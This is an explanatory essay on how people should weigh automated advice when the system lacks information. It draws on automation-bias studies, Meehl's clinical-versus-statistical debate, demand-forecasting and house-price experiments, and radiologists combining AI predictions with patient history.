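# Automated advice under time pressure when the system lacks key information

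## The decision problem: advice, missing information and a deadline

Automated advice is a recommendation that a computer system produces for a person who must then act. Navigation apps give it to drivers, diagnostic software to doctors, planning tools to pilots and airline dispatchers, and targeting systems to military commanders. Each system relies on the data it receives, which often omit something important. With plenty of time, the person can look for the missing information, phone someone or wait. The decision is hard when the person must choose whether to follow the advice without that information.

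A driver is approaching a fork in a country road after a night of rain. Her navigation app recommends the left branch, along the river, as the quicker route. The app has a map and some recent traffic speeds, but no data on flooding. She can see water across the river road, and she will reach the fork in about ten seconds.

The driver is the *operator*, the person who receives the advice and makes or carries out the decision. The water is *missing context*, information that bears on the decision but that the system does not take into account. Because the driver can see the water, it is also *private information*, which is missing context that the operator has. Her *time budget*, how long she has before delay itself does harm, is ten seconds. If she turns right, she makes an *override*, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

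*Overreliance* is following advice that the operator had grounds to reject, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that the operator had grounds to follow. Both depend on the operator's grounds, not on the outcome. A driver who ignores the app on a whim underrelies on it, even if she happens to avoid a flood she had no reason to expect. The definitions are hard to apply in practice because accident reports and experiments mostly record outcomes.

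### Automation bias

*Automation bias*, one route to overreliance, is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, much of it by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two errors that the bias can produce. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

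Skitka's team put 80 undergraduates through a simplified flight simulation. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons at points along a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and all but one student followed at least one.

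Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain this well, because the students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time. Students who had the aid got about 89 of the 100 events right, against 84 for those who did not, but they did worse on the events where it failed. These were students at a desk, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of airline crews, but the same pattern is worth watching for.

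Skitka also set out two rival explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the contradicting gauge, or they may look and then discount it. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because a more prominent gauge mainly helps people who didn't look.

### What can be missing, and who has it

Missing context comes in four kinds, and the driver at the fork could meet any of them.

- The operator's own state: she is fighting sleep, and the river road is narrow and unlit.
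- Local conditions: there is water on the road.
- Preferences and priorities: she would give up ten minutes to avoid reversing a trailer on a single-track bridge.
- Facts that nobody has yet entered or updated: the council closed the road an hour ago and the map still shows it open.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) uses "unobservables" for features that influence the outcome but are not available to the model. The term covers the flood, the closure and the sleepiness, but it fits preferences badly. The driver's dislike of the bridge does not affect which road is quicker, although it does change how much quicker the river road would have to be before she took it. A system can therefore predict perfectly and still recommend the wrong thing for the user. Facts that nobody has entered are the most common kind of missing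 information and, in principle, the easiest to supply. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) gives the example of a detailed health record that does not yet exist in electronic form.

The same model allows for cases where the machine has private information, and where the person cannot tell which recommendations it considered and dropped. In most real cases, each side has information that the other lacks. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, sorted comparisons of human and statistical judgment by whether the two sets of information were separate, identical, one inside the other, or partly overlapping. Nearly all the research they reviewed had given people and formulas identical information, or had given the person everything in the formula and more. They found that partial overlap was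 rare and hard to interpret. So the older literature, though large, mostly studied a simpler situation than the one a pilot or a doctor now faces.

Sometimes neither the person nor the system has the missing information. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to run into old friends in the first days out of prison. Such a meeting may decide whether the parole succeeds, but no interviewer or formula can take it into account beforehand. Similarly, if the flood lies around a bend, the driver has no more information than her app, and so no basis for overriding it. She can find out more if there is time, or choose the option that is easier to undo. Blaming her afterwards for trusting the app would wrongly assume that she knew about the flood.

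### Meehl's broken leg

Having information the system lacks does not by itself justify overriding its advice. Psychologists worked on this point long before today's systems existed, in a dispute over whether clinicians or statistical formulas better predict what people will do. The standard example comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a probability of 0.84 that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Nobody would stand by that estimate after learning that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

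Meehl accepted that override, but he worried that people see too many broken legs. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, illustrated the worry with 100 yes-or-no predictions. The clinician and the formula agree on 80 of them, so they score the same on those. The clinician overrides the formula on the other 20. If 12 of those overrides were right, the clinician would finish four cases ahead. But across 136 studies, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about level in another 64, and the clinician was more accurate in 8. In most of these studies the clinician also had extra information. So the overrides, taken together, were not right more often than wrong.

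Clinicians can believe the opposite because they remember the cases they improved and forget those they made worse. Grove and Meehl also explained why the hip cast is a poor model for everyday overrides. Anyone can see a cast, and everyone agrees on how it affects mobility, but a parole board's impression that a prisoner has changed can't be checked by looking, and people don't agree on what it implies.

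Grove and Meehl acknowledged a gap in their argument. In many disagreements between clinician and formula, the clinician has no special fact and has weighed the same facts less well, or less consistently from one case to the next. Those errors could outweigh the gains from a smaller number of good overrides based on special facts, in which case banning the good overrides would make results worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They provisionally advised allowing overrides based on a special fact, but setting a high threshold for them.

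Other evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, people picked winners of a baseball award with the help of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups would have done better by always following it. Yet the same review lists medical studies in which doctors who had examined the patient did better than a scoring system or a formula. Those doctors may have noticed something that the system had no way to use, though a later version of one of the scoring systems did better than the doctors. The most likely explanation is that overriding a system improves decisions when the person knows a fact the system lacks, and worsens them when the person is only reinterpreting facts it already has.

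### How strong a sign has to be

Odds make the "high threshold" concrete. Suppose that the app is right 80% of the time at forks like this one, which is odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. When the driver notices a sign of trouble, she should update those odds as follows:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the advice is right ÷ chance of the sign if the advice is wrong)

Suppose several cars come back up the river road towards her, which is eight times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the advice is right fall from 4:1 to 4:8, or 1:2. It now has one chance in three of being right, and she should override it. Suppose instead that she has seen only deep puddles on the verge, which are twice as likely if the advice is wrong. The odds then fall from 4:1 to 4:2, or 2:1. She should be less sure of the advice but still turn left.

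With two options, and if wrongly following the advice is as bad as wrongly overriding it, the break-even point here is a sign that is four times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. This threshold rises with the system's accuracy, to nearly sixteen times for an aid that is right 94% of the time, like the one in Skitka's experiment. Her students had such a sign because their gauges were never wrong. The hip cast meets the threshold just as easily, but most of what people notice at work does not.

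An operator who gives advice the same weight in every case, a habit called constant weighting, would treat the puddles and the returning cars alike. An operator can also easily apply the 80% to conditions it wasn't measured in, though a success rate from dry summer days is a poor guide to a wet night. Another easy mistake is to count evidence twice, as when a driver marks the advice down for slow traffic that the app has already taken into account.

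*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out the general version. A person has some information about the state of the world, an AI system supplies a further signal, and the person picks the decision with the lowest expected loss given both. Its example is a physician who combines training, experience and what came up in the consultation with the output of a diagnostic system. The rule counts losses as well as probabilities, so it can account for preferences. In the puddles example, the odds favor the river road 2 to 1. With her trailer, the driver loses 30 minutes if she meets the flood and 10 if she takes the other road needlessly. She therefore loses 10 minutes on average by following the advice (a third of 30) and 6.7 by overriding it (two thirds of 10), so she should override it even though it is probably correct about the road.

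### What a check is worth

Time can now be added to the example. There is no trailer, the puddles and the odds of 2 to 1 stay the same, and either wrong choice delays the driver by 10 minutes. If she follows the advice at once, she has a one in three chance of losing 10 minutes, an average loss of 3.3 minutes. She could instead pull over and ring the farm by the river, where somebody can tell her for certain whether the road is open. She should call if it takes 2 minutes, but if it takes 5, she would lose more time on average than by driving on, so she should drive on even though the call would settle the matter.

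Weak signs matter more when deciding whether to check the advice than when deciding whether to override it. Before she saw the puddles, the advice had a one in five chance of being wrong and following it would lose her 2 minutes on average, so a call of two and a half minutes was not worthwhile. The puddles raise the average loss to 3.3 minutes, which is enough to justify the call but not to reject the advice. An unreliable check saves less time. If the farmer is right only nine times in ten, the call still leaves an average loss of 1 minute, so it saves 2.3 minutes rather than 3.3, and a delay of 2 minutes is only just worthwhile.

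Checks made within the time budget cause no harmful delay, so the operator should make any that might change the decision. After that, every check causes some harm through delay, and at some point this harm exceeds what the answer could prevent. If neither the operator nor the system has the missing fact by then, the original odds of 4 to 1 still apply, and following the advice is the right decision even if the road floods that night.

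Nobody does these calculations in ten seconds, so they are more useful beforehand, to the people who write procedures and design displays, and afterwards, to whoever has to judge what an operator did.

### Five questions for any case

Comparing a flight deck with a hospital ward requires asking the same questions about both. What information was missing? Did the operator know it, or somebody else within reach, or nobody? How long was there to act before delay did harm? What did people do with the advice? How did the design of the interface or the procedure help or hinder them?

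*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies systems that select which features of a case to show a person. The designer usually can't tell what else that person has noticed. The paper proves that when the designer doesn't know what private information the person might have, a selection policy that is optimal for someone with none also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Intuitively, extra information cannot hurt a person who uses it correctly. But the proof covers only a "sophisticated" decision-maker, one who draws the right inferences from what the system shows. Real users may not do this reliably, since Skitka's students followed the faulty aid about two times in three even with perfect gauges in front of them.

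## Forecasting demand with a fact the algorithm cannot see

The students in Skitka's study used a faulty aid while tracking a target and watching gauges, so it is hard to say how many of their errors came from having too much to do. Sales forecasting avoids this problem because a forecaster can take as long as she likes to combine an algorithm's figure with a fact the algorithm lacks. If she still goes wrong, the cause is how she combined them.

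Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, built this situation into a series of experiments. In the first, participants went online to predict demand for 20 products, with an algorithm's prediction available for each. Demand followed a simple formula:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature + noise

The algorithm used only the public feature, so it predicted 131 + 1.6 × public feature. Only the participant could see the private feature. The noise was random variation that nobody could forecast, so the best possible prediction is the formula without the noise.

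### Why splitting the difference goes wrong

Suppose one product is an umbrella and another is a lamp. Both have a public feature of 50, so the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211 for each. The umbrella's private feature is −100, perhaps because the forecaster has heard that a shop across the road will soon give away umbrellas. This lowers expected demand by 75, to 136. The lamp's private feature is only 4, which raises expected demand by 3, to 214.

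The forecaster's own guesses are 160 for the umbrella and 190 for the lamp. She isn't sure whether to trust herself or the algorithm, so she averages each guess with the algorithm's forecast and answers 185.5 and 200.5. Her umbrella answer is twice as far off as her own guess, and she would have done better on the lamp by copying the algorithm.

Researchers who study advice-taking describe such answers by the *weight on advice*:

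weight = (final answer − own guess) ÷ (advice − own guess)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she copied it. Hers was 0.5 both times. Balakrishnan and colleagues call such constant weighting "naïve advice weighting".

The weight ought to depend on how far off each source is likely to be. Suppose that her own guesses miss by about 24, as often too high as too low. The weight that keeps her squared error smallest on average is then

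24² ÷ (24² + the algorithm's miss²)

The algorithm's forecast is off by 75 for the umbrella, so the best weight for her to give it is about 0.09, which means almost ignoring it. For the lamp, the forecast is off by 3 and the best weight is about 0.98, which means almost copying it.

Because she gives the algorithm the same weight in both forecasts, she overrelies on it for the umbrella and underrelies on it for the lamp. Asking whether she trusts it too much or too little overall is therefore not very useful. If she were told to trust it more and raised her weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the error in her lamp forecast would fall from 13.5 to 9.3, but the error in her umbrella forecast would rise from 49.5 to 59.7.

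Another problem is that no choice of weight can give the right answer for either product. An average of two numbers falls between them, but the right answer for the umbrella, 136, is below both her guess and the algorithm's figure, and the right answer for the lamp is above both. Averaging is most useful when two sources tend to err in opposite directions, because their errors then partly cancel. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied people who are unsure how good their own information is compared with the AI's. They proved that if the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, such people can still find strategies that guarantee an improvement. But the forecaster and the algorithm err in the same direction on these two products, since both are too high on the umbrella and too low on the lamp.

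### What the participants did

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared three conditions, in which the private feature was always minor, always major, or a mixture of the two. A person can do well in the first condition by always relying heavily on the algorithm, and tolerably in the second by always relying on it lightly. In both, giving the algorithm a fixed weight can look like good judgment. Only the mixed condition requires people to change that weight from one product to the next.

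People in the mixed condition gave the algorithm's forecasts a nearly constant weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Constant weighting may partly explain why Grove and Meehl's clinicians so rarely beat a formula. Someone who always gives her own judgment the same weight departs from the formula even in the many cases where she has nothing to add, and departs too little in the few where she does.

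### Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses

Hedging is less foolish than it looks from the arithmetic, because a forecaster often can't tell whether the algorithm's forecast already includes her fact. People have the same difficulty at work. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues report in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that call screeners at a child maltreatment hotline told interviewers they were unsure which information their risk model had. Pilots also ask which factors a system uses when it recommends an airport to divert to.

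The second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a remedy called *feature transparency*, which means telling operators which inputs the system uses. Participants were not told how the algorithm turned those inputs into a prediction, but their prediction error still fell by 25%, and they became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm. Describing the algorithm's training data brought no significant improvement. A likely reason is that such a description helps people judge how good an algorithm is in general, which could help them choose a constant weight for its predictions but not identify which products need a different weight.

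Feature transparency also differs from an explanation of why the system gave a particular answer. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects held steady, explanations would improve overall accuracy for any system that is right more than about 52% of the time, but all the losses would occur in cases where the operator needed to override the system. An explanation gives the operator reasons to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. A list of inputs lets her compare what the system used with what she knows, without giving her reasons to accept the answer.

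### Adjusting the algorithm's figure instead of averaging

In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging at all. They steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to move from the algorithm's prediction. This cut prediction error by 34%.

For the umbrella, the forecaster would start from 211 and estimate only how much the giveaway across the road changes demand, instead of making a complete forecast of her own. This helps because most of the error in her own forecasts doesn't come from the private feature. Her guess for the lamp was 24 too low, though the private feature changed demand by only 3. Nearly all of that error came from misjudging the public feature or the baseline, which the algorithm handles correctly. Averaging her forecast with the algorithm's keeps half of that error.

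| How she answers | Umbrella (best answer 136) | Lamp (best answer 214) | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the algorithm | 211 | 211 | 39 |
| Keeps her own guess | 160 | 190 | 24 |
| Splits the difference | 185.5 | 200.5 | 31.5 |
| Keeps her guess for the umbrella, copies the algorithm for the lamp | 160 | 211 | 13.5 |
| Adjusts the algorithm's figure, but by half as much as she should | 173.5 | 212.5 | 19.5 |
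| Adjusts the algorithm's figure by the right amount | 136 | 214 | 0 |

Even if she underestimates the private feature's effect by half, adjusting gives a smaller average error on these two products than any constant weight between 0 and 1. Choosing the better source for each product would reduce the error further, but she would have to know which source was better.

In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking experts for a whole forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should adjust for information only they have. They proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people are inconsistent, and their experiments with students and online workers supported this. A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well either way. The advantage grows with the random error people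 make in using information the algorithm also has, and shrinks with the random error they make in using their private information. The method is therefore more useful for an expert who has one clear private fact but uses the shared information inconsistently than for one whose private information is a vague impression.

Flicker (2025) devised a procedure that leaves even less of the arithmetic to the person. It takes managers' forecasts, corrects them for known biases and converts them into a range of likely demand, which a computer uses to work out how much stock to order. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the procedure did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms across eight experiments. Some of those experiments gave people their private information as images or sounds, which is closer to how a nurse or a pilot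 gets it.

### House prices with three features missing

The hotline screeners' uncertainty led Holstein and colleagues to run their own experiment, which got a different result. They recruited 664 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific and social media, and asked each to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. For the first 12 houses, they learned the true price after each guess. For the other 12, which served as the test, they received no feedback.

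The researchers withheld three of the eight facts from the model: the rating of material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. They also chose the houses so that the missing facts pointed to a higher price for half of them and a lower price for the other half, which meant nobody could succeed by always adding a bit.

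One group of participants received no prompts. A second group learned at the start which three facts the model lacked. The third group got the same information at the start, then saw a reminder with every house and the three facts highlighted in yellow.

The repeated reminders changed how people reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues tested how well they could reconstruct each person's predictions from only the model's figure and the three missing facts. With reminders, the part of the predictions they couldn't explain this way fell by almost half, and all of that drop came from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without reminders, many of these experienced people had priced the house themselves instead of using the model's figure. "The model predictions did not help my own predictions at all," one wrote, giving the missing information as a reason. With reminders,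 they were more likely to start from the model's figure and adjust it for bathrooms and finish, much like the method that worked in the third demand experiment.

The prompts did not reliably improve people's accuracy. On average, people came closer to the true price than the model did, by about $17,500 with no prompts, $15,600 with only the initial prompt, and $20,200 with reminders. Neither prompted group differed significantly from the group without prompts.

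Experience also mattered. The single prompt at the start made predictions worse among people who had done little browsing. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it lowered trust in the model without showing people what to do instead, whereas the repeated reminders kept people's doubts focused on three particular facts. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The estimated harm was small and only just reached the usual threshold for significance. The analysis also accounted for differences between houses but not for each person contributing 12 predictions, an omission that tends to make a result look firmer than it is.

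The null result deserves similar caution because the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit for experienced people who received reminders. They had the largest estimated improvement and were the group that had changed their method. But only about 170 of the 664 participants counted as experienced, spread over three conditions, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Why one worked and the other did not

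The two interventions give people nearly the same information. Feature transparency lists what the algorithm uses and the yellow highlighting marks what it lacks, so anyone with all the features on the screen can work out one list from the other. The wording is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference, and the tasks are a more likely explanation.

Prompts could add little for the people pricing houses, who had already learned much of what the prompts would tell them. They had eight facts to scan and 12 rounds of immediate feedback, and participants in every condition, even those without prompts, learned to use the finish rating and the number of bathrooms. When asked afterwards how they had made their predictions, 80% mentioned at least one of the three missing facts. But in the mixed demand condition, people were clearly failing to separate the products where their information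 mattered from those where it didn't, so there was a large error to correct.

The house prompt also gave equal prominence to facts that differed greatly in usefulness. Adding the finish rating to the model improved its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points and adding bathrooms gave another 4.6, but heating added only 0.8, because the model's other inputs already reflected most of what heating reveals about price. A person who adjusts for such a fact may count it twice. Inexperienced participants who had received a prompt tried to use heating during the practice rounds but stopped once feedback showed it didn't help. The demand task, by contrast, had a single private feature with a fixed effect on sales, so participants who knew the algorithm lacked it also knew what to adjust for.

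If this reading is right, a prompt should help most where people have many facts in front of them and rarely find out how their decisions turned out. Holstein and colleagues expect the same and point to the hotline screeners, who have hundreds of features available and no immediate feedback, but their experiment didn't test those conditions. Such prompts can also be hard to write for real systems. A fact is often missing from a model because nobody has recorded it, and without records the designer can't check whether it would add anything to the model's existing inputs.

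### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Studies of businesses have found that overrides help in some cases but not others. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a car-parts chain, where letting merchants change the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average. Products with little sales history were among those that gained most. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while large cuts, like the one needed for the umbrella, usually helped. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers at Alibaba's warehouses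 departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing overall. Some packers had information that gave them a better solution, but others were avoiding instructions that were awkward to carry out. When Sun and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to anticipate these departures, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%.

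### From a sales forecast to an emergency

The demand experiments show that constant weighting can occur without a deadline. This matters for emergencies because giving an operator more time may let her find a missing fact, but it won't by itself teach her how much the fact should count.

The effect sizes may not carry over to trauma surgeons, who have spent years learning which signs matter. But experience doesn't always reduce the problem, since the experienced house browsers were the most inclined to discard a useful model because it was incomplete.

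Both experiments also presented the private information as a labelled value on a screen. In an emergency, the operator has to notice the information first, and it may be a patient's colour or a change in the sound of an engine. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They cite research in which asking experts to write down their criteria led them to use ones that were easier to put into words but less reliable. A prompt that helps people account for bathrooms could therefore do harm at a patient's bedside, and it would also take time to read.

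The choices also differ in form, because a forecaster can give an intermediate answer such as 185.5, while a pilot must choose one airport or the other. When operators can only follow or override the advice, a researcher has to observe many decisions to detect constant weighting. It appears when operators follow the advice at about the same rate however strong their own information is.

In these tasks, forecasting too high was also about as bad as forecasting too low, and neither did lasting damage, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people decide when one mistake is minor and the other fatal. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, reports that Snyder and colleagues found people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. If time pressure makes people give more weight to advice equally in every case, it will improve decisions like the one about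 the lamp and worsen those like the one about the umbrella.

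## Radiologists who know the patient's history

A white patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI system that works only from the image lacks this information, but a radiologist can read about the cough in the patient's notes. Unlike the private feature in the demand experiments, her private information comes as a phrase in a doctor's referral, and she has to decide herself how much weight to give it.

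In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions with and without the patient's clinical history. They recruited most of the radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and took the cases from the records of 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that estimates the probability of various chest conditions. Every radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the AI's probabilities added, some with the clinical history added (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. They gave the probability of each condition on a slider, with no time limit. Sixty-eight of them read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how far its predictions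 moved each radiologist's estimates.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in the experiment means closeness to the combined verdict of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the history.

### What the AI and the history each added

The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (the white patch) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

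| | X-ray alone | Effect of adding the AI | Effect of adding the history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the experts' verdict (0 is perfect) | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict. The AI made no detectable difference to their accuracy on average, although it outperformed 78% of the radiologists on its own and their estimates moved nearly a fifth of the way towards its probabilities. It also didn't save them time. Providing both the history and the AI gave no extra benefit beyond their separate effects.

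The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Its predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero, but did harm when they put it near the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

The evidence that the history helps is weaker than the main result suggests. The experts who set the standard had read the same notes as the participants, which may have led both groups to the same mistakes as well as the same insights. When Agarwal and colleagues used a standard based on participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit disappeared. The benefit was also too small to distinguish from zero when the experts' verdict was clear. The AI's ranking also depends on the standard, because it outperformed fewer than half of the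 radiologists when the standard was the other participants' consensus.

The finding that the AI had a small average effect is more robust. Across the alternative analyses, the effect ranged from a slight improvement to a modest harm. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same radiologists' answers on 15 findings, scoring each answer as right or wrong, and found that accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

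### How an ideal radiologist would use the prediction

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal one who updates her beliefs correctly. They described each person's final estimate with a formula in log odds, which turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

final log odds = *b* × log of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from her own reading

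For the ideal radiologist, both weights are 1. She also credits the AI's prediction only with the information it adds to her own reading, which may be much less than it would give someone who hadn't looked at the image.

Real radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, against 0.88 for their own reading, a form of underreliance that the paper calls "automation neglect". They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, a mistake usually called *correlation neglect*, or double counting. A model with both mistakes fitted the radiologists' estimates better than two models in which they allowed for the overlap.

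The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for neglect of the AI. When the researchers first adjusted the radiologists' own estimates to match how often a condition was present, the two weights were 0.60 and 0.64, so most of the apparent neglect disappeared. The double-counting model still fitted best.

### Counting one shadow twice

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have pneumonia or not, and the radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as likely if he has it. Her odds are now 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction is also 4 to 1, based on the same shadow. If she multiplies the two, she gets 16 to 1, or 94%, but she has counted the shadow twice, and the evidence still supports only 80%.

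She then reads in the notes that he has had a cough for two weeks. Suppose that such a cough is three times as likely with pneumonia than without it, whatever the X-ray looks like. Because the cough is new evidence, unlike the AI's prediction, she should multiply her odds by three. This raises them from 4:1 to 12:1, or a 92% chance of pneumonia.

Underweighting the AI partly protects her from double counting. With a weight of 0.26, the AI's 4 to 1 evidence counts for only about 1.4 to 1, and she ends up at 85% instead of 94%. If the AI's evidence came from a separate patch that she had missed, the right answer would be 94%, but she would still say 85% because she gives the AI the same weight in both cases.

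Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate. Bennouna (2026) reached this conclusion for yes-or-no decisions in general in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Too little trust can compensate for double counting, so the best level of trust depends on the AI and on how much its information overlaps with the person's. From data on people answering questions with a chatbot's help, Bennouna estimated that they gave the AI's information about a quarter of the ideal weight. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o, but by almost nothing with the smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

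Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. About 15% of the cases in the radiology experiment had the condition in question, so an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence for it. A radiologist who already thinks the probability is 40% and treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise her estimate to 62%, or to about 46% if she gives the prediction a quarter of its proper weight. But suppose the AI usually gives about 50% for images that she would put at 40%. A prediction of 30% is then lower than she should have expected, so she should lower her estimate.

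Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5% of assessments, a radiologist who treated the AI as independent would move in the opposite direction from an ideal radiologist. In those cases, radiologists ended up 0.042 further from the experts' verdict with the AI's help, while an ideal radiologist would have ended up 0.085 closer. Underweighting alone can't cause this, because a person who gives her own reading its proper weight and the AI's new evidence too little still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes her decision, it would have changed the ideal radiologist's too.

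The radiologists made these mistakes even though they had feature transparency. They had read in the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to answer a question about this correctly before they could start. They could therefore tell that only they had the patient's history, but they could not tell how much of what they had noticed in the image was already part of the AI's prediction.

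### When overlap makes advice harmful

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out how much overlap a person who double counts can tolerate. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If this is below one half, even a weak AI improves her estimates. Above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, and it starts to help only when

AI's precision > (2 × overlap − 1) × (precision of prior knowledge + precision of her own clues)

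Precision here means one divided by the variance of the error, so more informative clues have higher precision. The table applies the model to someone whose prior knowledge and own clues each have a precision of 1, with an overlap of 60%. The entries are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, allowing for overlap | AI alone |
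| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The weak AI slightly harms the person who double counts. An AI as well informed as she is helps her, and the two together do better than either alone. Once the AI is one and a half times as well informed as she is, she would do better to leave the estimate to it. However, someone who allowed for the overlap would do best in every row, so in this model the case for removing the person depends on her double counting as well as on the AI's strength. With these numbers, if the overlap reached three quarters, a person who double counts and uses the AI would never do better than the better of the two alone.

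A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the person already knows. In the framework, if an AI improves by gathering more clues from the same pool, the share that the person already has stays about the same. An AI that gets better at reading chest X-rays still won't take the patient's cough into account. The framework paper therefore suggests training systems to predict what people miss.

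Their example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand shows how much independent evidence can matter. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. Two positive results based on separate evidence raise it to 83%. But if both results come from the same smudge on the same image, and the AI adds nothing to the doctor's reading, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who wrongly assumed the results were independent would be treating a patient who was very probably healthy.

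### Using the surprise in a prediction

A person can do better by comparing the AI's prediction with the one she would have expected from her own reading. This is why 30% could be reassuring in the example above. Byun and Wilder use the same comparison to prove that opposite errors guarantee an improvement. Their method takes the part of the AI's forecast that the person's own forecast doesn't predict, and moves her answer slightly in that direction.

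If the AI tends to be too low when she is too high, this surprise points towards the truth on average. She can then gain from a cautious adjustment without knowing exactly how good the AI is, as long as she can safely assume a minimum relationship between its forecasts and the truth. She also has to know how its forecasts usually vary with hers, which she can learn by comparing them on many cases, even before anyone knows the right answers.

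The guarantee is harder to obtain when the person and the AI err in the same direction. The AI's minimum usefulness, scaled down according to how accurate the person already is, must then exceed the error they share. An expert therefore needs a better AI, or less shared error, than a novice.

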